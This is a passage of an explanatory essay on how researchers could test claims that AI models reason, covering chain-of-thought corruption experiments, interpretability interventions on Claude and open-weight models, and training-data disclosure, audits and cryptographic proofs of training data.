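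Jia and Mu conclude that the text mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks but starts to determine it as tasks get harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from MMLU, where the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts, even though the format was the same. But a model that accepts a false statement about a fact it is unsure of may be deferring to the text rather than reasoning from it. Scoring errors also inflated the figure for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample that people labelled, the rate was 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

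The long sums are more informative about reasoning. A wrong number changed the answer in 64.5% of cases and a false statement in only 18.6%, as one would expect if the model uses the written numbers as intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this reading with experiments in which removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chain had little effect on performance.

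A correct answer after an error is inserted into a model's chain of thought doesn't show that the model ignored the text. The question is still in its input, so the model can redo the step. It may also detect the mistake, which requires using the text. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, trained specifically for reasoning, followed errors in only 2.7% of MMLU cases and 16.8% of BIG-Bench Hard cases. Jia and Mu think this is because its training had taught it to check its work.

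When a chain ends by stating its answer, such tests can exaggerate how much the last reasoning steps matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first deleted the closing answer line and left all the reasoning in place. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always got the problem wrong when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

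Jia and Mu avoid part of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step. Some of their false statements name a wrong answer, but on MMLU those had about the same effect as the others. Garcia also recommends checking how often the model is right without a chain, since a chain can't matter much if the model can answer from the question alone.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored every step in the chains of much larger open-weight models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how far this moved the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to see whether it could lead to the answer without their help. The score is the average size of the two effects:

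score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

If altering a step lowers the answer's probability by 2 percentage points in an intact chain and by 40 in an altered one, the step's score is 0.21. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lower-scoring half of another model's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but removing the high-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

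So a typical chain mixes steps that affect the answer with steps that don't, and both kinds can look equally sensible. A step with a low score can still be useful. For example, checking a correct result leaves the answer unchanged, but the same check might have caught a mistake.

All these tests require the actual text of the chain of thought. OpenAI has kept the raw chains of its reasoning models private since 2024, and according to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Kambhampati's group points out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that users of such products see a summary, while the later stages of training act on the hidden text. Nobody outside the company can alter a step in a summary and have the model continue from it. This also applies to the ten summaries of attempts that OpenAI published in October.

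### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers with access to a model's weights can do to its internal computation what Jia and Mu did to its text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. It might have stored the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have found the state and then its capital.

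To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They then traced which features strengthened which others. The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, and the Texas features combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". But the second network is an approximation, so at that point the two-step account was still a hypothesis about Claude.

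To test whether Claude identified the state before the capital, the researchers suppressed its internal features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. They left the word "Dallas" in the sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had only retrieved a stored link from Dallas to Austin, it should still have answered "Austin", because that link would not depend on the Texas features. The change in its answer is what we would expect if it first found the state and then looked up the capital.

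When the researchers pushed Claude towards California, its output was the state capital rather than just any Californian answer, such as Los Angeles, so the rest of the question still had an effect. When they instead suppressed the features for state capitals, the output wasn't a capital. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

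The swap doesn't show how much the Texas step contributed to the original answer. The researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used a shortcut alongside the two steps. A strong intervention could have overridden that shortcut. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on knowing the training data. Claude's corpus may well have contained a sentence linking Dallas to the capital of its state. If so, the correct answer "Austin" would be almost no evidence of reasoning, but that sentence would not explain why swapping the state changes the answer to "Sacramento".

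Claude's two lookups combined two facts, which is more than reproducing a finished answer, but they only partly meet Nwadike and colleagues' stricter definition of reasoning. The capital Claude looked up depended on the state it had found, but Claude did not decide to stop, because the computation for each token runs through the same number of layers.

### How models add

Two-digit sums are few enough for a model to memorize, so correct answers alone can't show how it solves them. That makes these sums a good case for looking inside the model. Two groups have studied how models do them without writing any steps, and they describe the mechanism differently.

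In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. To find which parts of the network affect the answer, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to give the right answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another may respond because the first number is even. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more probable, and together they make 158 the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums.

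Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so their models were largely the same. They found that these models represent a number *a* as a point on a kind of helix, described by *a* itself and by pairs of values

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair works like the hand of a clock with *T* hours. For the number 36, the hand on a ten-hour clock points to 6. Moving it forward 59 hours to add 59 takes it to 5, the last digit of 95. The two-hour clock shows whether the sum is even or odd, and the 100-hour clock distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99. On this account, the models add by turning the first number's hands forward by the second number and reading the answer from their new positions.

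To test this, the researchers ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the one their helix formula gives for *a*. This moved the answer towards the correct sum for *a* by 7.2 points on their scale. Inserting the model's real state for *a* moved it by 8.3 points, and using a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix moved it by only 6.1. But the helix did worse than that summary when the task was dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving simple equations, so it doesn't capture everything these models use to represent numbers.

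The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could depend on the ten-hour clock, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could depend on the part of the helix that increases with the number. The accounts differ on how orderly the process is. If GPT-J uses a clock, moving the hand of the ten-hour clock by one place should change the last digit in the same way for nearly every sum, but if it uses a loose collection of heuristics, the effect should vary a lot from sum to sum.

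Either way, the models calculate their answers instead of looking up stored sums. The findings are therefore evidence against retrieval on problems where scores alone could not provide it. But few people would call this reasoning, just as few would say that a pocket calculator reasons. It also doesn't meet Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because the same operations run regardless of the intermediate results.

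*State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens of a written chain as what carries a computation from one pass through the network to the next. When a model writes down an intermediate result, such as the carry in a long addition, the next pass can use it, and the result can determine what the model does next and whether it stops. The text therefore plays an important role in the computation even if the English words around the numbers describe the process badly.

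### What could refute a mechanism

An explanation of a model's internal computation is easy to fit to a known result. To make the explanation refutable, researchers have to specify which parts of the network produce the result and predict what will happen when they change those parts. Nikankin and colleagues predicted that switching off the neurons for one heuristic would reduce accuracy most on the sums that heuristic applies to. On average it did, although accuracy on those sums fell only from about 95% to 66%, because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

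They had also predicted that Llama gets a sum wrong when too few heuristics apply to it, but on average, more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right. The more likely cause is that the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support on the sums it got wrong.

Researchers need controls because damaging almost any part of a network can affect its answers. Nikankin and colleagues also switched off equal numbers of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply to the sum, and this did much less harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and inserting it had no meaningful effect. Researchers can also usefully apply the method to a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism there, it can find mechanisms that don't exist.

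Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jia and Mu trained a classifier that predicted from Gemma's internal states, with 86% accuracy, whether the model would follow an error. But when they shifted the states along the corresponding direction, Gemma's behaviour did not change. Using eight directions at once changed it in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed an error. Zhao and colleagues found a direction by comparing steps that affected the answer with steps that didn't, and report that shifting the states along it can make a model use or ignore a step. Ye and colleagues found internal evidence that their iGSM model plans, but only an intervention could show that the model used the information they found.

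A mechanism should also explain behaviour on inputs that had no part in its discovery. One feature in Claude responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that it was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998. The last digit wouldn't have changed in this way if the model had been recalling a stored citation.

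### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

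The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. The researchers found 85 parts of it, known as circuits, that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks usually had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

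One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation only has to predict what a model does and let people control it, in which case having several explanations may not matter. Another is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for every part of the network and justify leaving any part out. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments. A third reply is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The problem may also be milder in large language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, but they say that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

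Whether competing explanations weaken a claim of reasoning depends largely on what they disagree about. Two accounts of the Dallas question could place the Texas step in different parts of Claude and still support the claim, which requires only that the step exists. An equally good account with no intermediate step would cast doubt on it. The safest mechanistic claim is therefore one that holds under every explanation that has survived testing, even if it leaves out much of the detail.

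### Whether mechanisms predict better than scores

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want models to be right for the right reasons so that they can trust them. If mechanisms matter for trust, knowing about them should help predict how a model will do on problems unlike those in the test. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, starts from a claimed ability, works out what mechanisms a system would need to have it, and then asks whether a system without them could pass the proposed test. If it could, the test doesn't measure the ability. He adds that people should reject this approach if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanisms.

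Kalaitzidis would want the criteria for reasoning to distinguish inferences that stay valid in new combinations from the completion of familiar patterns. He has not tested this. His worked example is about a proposal for machines that learn autonomously and contains no experiment.

To run such a test, researchers could rank 20 open-weight models by benchmark score and again by how reliably swaps like the one from Texas to California change their answers. They could then check which ranking better predicts accuracy on a new kind of multi-step problem. If the benchmark does just as well, there is little practical reason to look inside the models. The mechanistic findings could still be true, because two systems can give the same answers by different means, as a calculator and a complete table of two-digit sums do. Secret training data also limits this test, because the problems must be new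 to all 20 models and researchers can't confirm that without seeing the data.

### Who can run these tests

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work on addition, because GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models are open-weight. Only Anthropic can repeat the swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it has not released the model's weights. It published interactive diagrams of its results, but outsiders would need the weights to check them or try a different intervention. Outsiders also lack the weights of OpenAI's and Google's strongest models, which were used for most of the announced discoveries.

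Outsiders can study very large models if the weights are open, as they are for Kimi-K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. But a mechanism found in one model may be missing from another, and Gemma, Llama and the DeepSeek model responded quite differently to Jia and Mu's altered steps. A finding about Kimi is therefore weak evidence of how Astra produced a particular proof.

Researchers who had the weights could not settle that quickly either. Lindsey and colleagues studied short prompts, usually tracing what led to a single word, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test whether a model had worked out the decisive step of a long proof, researchers would have to find the few tokens where that step first appeared, perhaps among more than a million.

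## What partial disclosure would make testable

Most of the tests so far can't be completed without something only the developer has, such as the corpus, the weights or the log of a search. Mossel wants developers to publish all of it. His guidelines require anyone who claims that a model reasons to provide the training algorithm, the training data with an effective tool for searching it, the finished model, and the full transcript of the interaction with it. For claims that AI makes scientists more productive, he also wants a list of the people involved, their levels of effort and the main resources they used.

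With all four items, others could in principle reproduce a discovery and look for its sources. But each item settles a different dispute, so a developer that cannot publish its training data could still settle one of them by publishing a transcript.

### What each item would settle and cost

Disclosing the training algorithm would show what tasks the model had been trained on. Marcus suspected that OpenAI's October model had learned from computer-generated proofs, and disclosure could confirm or refute this. The main drawback is that rivals could copy the method, which is a trade secret.

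With the data and the algorithm, outsiders could also retrain the model without a suspected source. IBM estimates that the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 832,102 GPU hours and cost about $2 million. The estimate appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers that IBM gave to the research centre. A retrained model might miss the proof by chance, so a tester would need several runs, and each would cost far more for a frontier model.

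Searchable training data would let researchers determine whether the model had trained on a close copy of a solution. It is also the hardest item to publish, because a corpus contains copyrighted books, personal information and licensed collections that the developer has no right to pass on. It may also contain logs in which evaluators typed secret test questions, which publication would reveal to every other developer.

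If developers released their models' weights, critics and companies could stop arguing about whether a failure came from an obsolete version. Researchers could also repeat experiments like the swap from Texas to California. But the company would be giving away its product and could not recall the weights if people misused them. For tests that need only the model's answers, keeping a frozen version available would be enough.

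The transcript would show what people contributed. If the only people in it are the company's own staff, privacy is a smaller problem than trade secrecy, because a rival could train its own model on the raw chains of thought. A company could avoid much of that risk by publishing only the text that people wrote or inserted, with timestamps. For the Navier–Stokes proof, that would include the Euler solution that staff put into other agents' prompts, but not most of the 2.7 million messages the agents wrote.

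### Whether Granite meets the conditions

Mossel writes that IBM's Granite code models meet his first three conditions. Mishra, Stallone and colleagues released the weights for research and commercial use, and *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes how they collected and filtered the training data. The paper names several public collections of code, but the data also included "additional public code repositories" from GitHub. GitHub's contents change constantly, so someone who followed the description today would get a different corpus.

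IBM's answers to Stanford, which mostly concern the later Granite 3 and 4 models, are more explicit. IBM does not distribute the training data publicly because of licensing restrictions. It names the data sets so that others can obtain the public ones, but some that it curated itself are unavailable. Granite therefore meets the condition on the model and roughly meets the one on the algorithm, since IBM has released a version of its pretraining code. It doesn't meet the condition on data, because the names of the data sets don't let outsiders search the full corpus.

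Claims that Olmo 3 and TypewriterLM reason are easier to test, because anyone can download and search their training data. But the disputed discoveries came from closed models.

### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. On the five indicators about the size, content and availability of training data, the average was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero.

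Even a perfect score would not let an outsider check whether a particular problem was in the training data. IBM scored 100% on those five indicators, but it got the point for outside access because Schellman, which audits IBM for a certificate, can see the data. The index generally requires companies to disclose only their five largest data sources.

Another indicator, on contamination, requires developers to measure and publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests they report results for. No company met it. IBM said it had not measured this overlap for Granite 3 but would for Granite 4. That figure would give outsiders a minimum for *c*, the share of test questions a model had seen.

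In the European Union some disclosure is compulsory. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content of every general-purpose model they place on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

- the size of the text data, in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens";
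- the names of large public data sets;
- the internet domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all those the developer crawled (fewer for small companies);
- whether the developer used conversations with its models, as a yes or no, and which of its services supplied user data;
- the month in which it last collected training data, and whether it keeps training the model on newer data.

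The template leaves out individual works by design. A summary might list a preprint server that holds millions of papers, but Miller could not tell from it whether the developer kept his paper. Thom could learn that OpenAI had trained on users' conversations, but not whether it had trained on his. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary and also covers only whole domains. Its AI Office can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether the company used a specific work.

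The date is the most useful entry in the summary for testing reasoning. It covers every stage of training, whereas a developer's stated cutoff may cover only pretraining. If a summary gives June 2026 and reports no later training, the developer has made a legally binding statement, which would be shown false if the model recited a page of one of OpenAI's October manuscripts. But developers must publish a summary only once a model reaches the EU market, so the duty probably did not yet apply to the unreleased model that wrote those manuscripts.

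Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, although models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027. OpenAI says it publishes the required summaries. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin report in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that they had trouble finding such summaries and came across some, including Google's and Anthropic's, almost by accident. Their tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

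California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires even less detail about sources, with only a "high-level summary" of the data sets behind a generative AI system. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions that reveal nothing specific about individual data sets.

### What courts have ordered

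Courts can force a developer to disclose more than these laws require. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by book authors in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 on rules that let the authors' representatives inspect the training data in a secure room at OpenAI, on a computer with no internet connection. In the New York Times's parallel case, the newspaper's lawyers and experts searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. They told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then accidentally erased some of their results. OpenAI disputed their account of what had gone wrong.

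In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the New York court also ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended for most new conversations in September. In November she ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

These orders show that outsiders can inspect a secret corpus without making it public. They don't help mathematicians much, because confidentiality rules cover what the lawyers find, and the lawyers were looking for books and news articles. A random sample of conversations would also almost certainly miss the few in which someone discussed a particular proof.

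### Inspection without publication

A third party, such as a university, could offer the same kind of access as a permanent service. The developer would give it an index of the corpus, and outsiders would send it passages to look up. At an assumed five cents per hour of processor time, building the index of Olmo 3's pretraining data would cost up to $3,500. Storage would add to that, and a larger corpus would need more processor time and storage, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

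Controlling what people can learn from the answers is harder. With enough queries, someone could piece together a copyrighted book or look up a private person. The service could therefore report only whether it found a match, and let specialists bound by confidentiality read the passage. It would also have to keep the queries from the developer, because a mathematician checking whether an unpublished proof was in the training data would otherwise reveal it to the developer.

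Users of the service would still have to trust that the developer had supplied the whole corpus. A cryptographic commitment makes it possible to detect whether documents were removed after the commitment was published. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The developer fingerprints every document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one remains, which it publishes on a known date. To show later that a document was in a corpus of 10 billion, it needs to reveal only the document and about 34 fingerprints. If it sorts the fingerprints before combining them, it can also prove that an exact file is absent by revealing the two adjacent fingerprints that the file's own fingerprint would fall between.

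But a copy with one extra comma has a different fingerprint, so proving that a text is absent from the corpus does almost nothing to rule out paraphrases of it. The commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the corpus it committed to.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to supply that missing link with what they call proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then checks three things:

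1. The starting weights and the order of the documents must follow from the data itself. The developer computes a seed *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *r*), where *H* is the hash function, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the documents and *r* is a short random number. A public program turns *s* into the starting weights and the order. Changing one document changes everything, so the developer cannot easily find a second corpus that fits the same training run.
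2. Each saved copy must remember what it has just read. The researchers measure this as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on the text in question. In their experiments, this difference was on average largest immediately after the model had trained on the text, so a copy that lacks the peak probably did not come from the claimed data.
3. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, for example because the weights changed unusually much, the verifier repeats it and compares the results.

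The first two checks need as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training run, because the verifier can test memory on 1% of the texts. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and on models with up to a billion parameters. It detected when a developer skipped 5% of the data in one stretch of training. It also detected when a developer secretly added program code equal to 5% of a stretch's data, but only after the verifier repeated that stretch of training.

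This method is still far too coarse to settle a dispute about one proof. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the secret 5% was about 25 million, far more than a whole benchmark, let alone a single paper. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know that data in advance. That is the stage where the copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were found in Olmo 3. The method could show that a developer had not swapped one corpus for another, but not that the developer had declared every document.

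Developers could also disclose their attempts rather than their data. Before a model starts work, its developer could register the problems, the model version, the number of attempts and the budget with an outside body, then report every outcome. To keep the list of problems from rivals, the developer could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it at first and reveal the problems later. If OpenAI had done this in September, outsiders could have checked its figure of about 4,000 problems. A developer could still try problems privately and register only the promising ones. First Proof prevents this by choosing the problems itself, and it also publishes the logs. A company unwilling to publish its logs could at least let an auditor read them.

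### Checking one theorem against a sealed corpus

The non-sofic group shows how these pieces could fit together. Suppose OpenAI claims that nothing in Astra's training data combined the ideas of the 2016 and 2019 papers in the way the proof does, and lets an auditor search the data under seal. The audit could go as follows:

1. Before the search, a group theorist writes down the key step and what will count as a match.
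2. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint of the corpus and compares it with one that OpenAI published before Astra found the proof. The corpus has to include the later stages of training and any user conversations.
3. Specialists rewrite 100 other proofs in new words, notations and languages, and the auditor hides them in a copy of the corpus. The share that the search recovers is an estimate of how often it finds a reworded proof.
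4. The auditor searches for the two papers, for documents that cite both, and for passages whose content resembles the key step. Specialists who know nothing about OpenAI's interests in the matter read the closest results.

The auditor could also answer the question that OpenAI's one-line denial left open for Thom. Thom could supply his ChatGPT sessions, and the auditor could search for similar text. Matching exact fingerprints would fail because OpenAI removes identifying details.

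If the auditor finds a document that contains the step, OpenAI's claim is false, whether or not Astra used the document.

If the auditor finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is. Suppose the search recovered 80 of the 100 hidden proofs, and a sceptic thought before the audit that there was a 20% chance the corpus contained the step. The chance that the step is there and the search missed it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that it isn't there is 0.8. The sceptic should therefore lower the estimate from 20% to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. Someone who began at 50% should end at about 17%. If the search had recovered only 40 of the hidden proofs, the first sceptic should end at about 13%. These figures assume that a real duplicate would be about as easy to find as the hidden proofs, but one written in the notation of a distant field may be harder to find.

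A "not found" answer would thus make close copies very unlikely and reworded ones less likely. It would not show that OpenAI had declared all its data, since the fingerprint covers only the data used to make it. It also would not show that the model produced the step, because a person could have typed it in or the model could have retrieved it from the web during the search. The auditor needs the transcript to rule out these last two possibilities.

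The table lists kinds of access with a claim that each one makes refutable.

| What outsiders can use | A claim they could refute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a frozen version | "This version solves at least 70% of new problems of this class" | 26 or fewer correct answers to 50 randomly drawn problems |
| Token probabilities | "The model never trained on this article", in which the publisher hid a random number | The model finds that number more probable than 999 other random numbers |
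| Weights | "The model finds the state before it finds the capital" | Swapping the state inside the model leaves the answer unchanged |
| An EU training summary and answers from the model | "The training data ended in June 2026" | The model recites a page first published in October |
| A register of all attempts | "The model solves 9% of the problems on this list" | The recorded outcomes give a lower share |
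| A sealed corpus with a search service | "No document in this corpus contains the key step" | A specialist finds one that does |
| A dated commitment and proof of training data | "The developer trained the model on this corpus" | The fingerprint differs, or repeating part of the training gives clearly different weights |
| The full transcript | "Nobody suggested the key step to the model" | A message or a document the model looked up contains it |
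| The corpus and the transcript | "The model supplied the key step itself" | The step appears in either, before the model wrote it |
| The corpus, the training code and enough computing power | "The model would have found the proof without this paper" | Several models retrained without the paper fail, while models retrained with it succeed |
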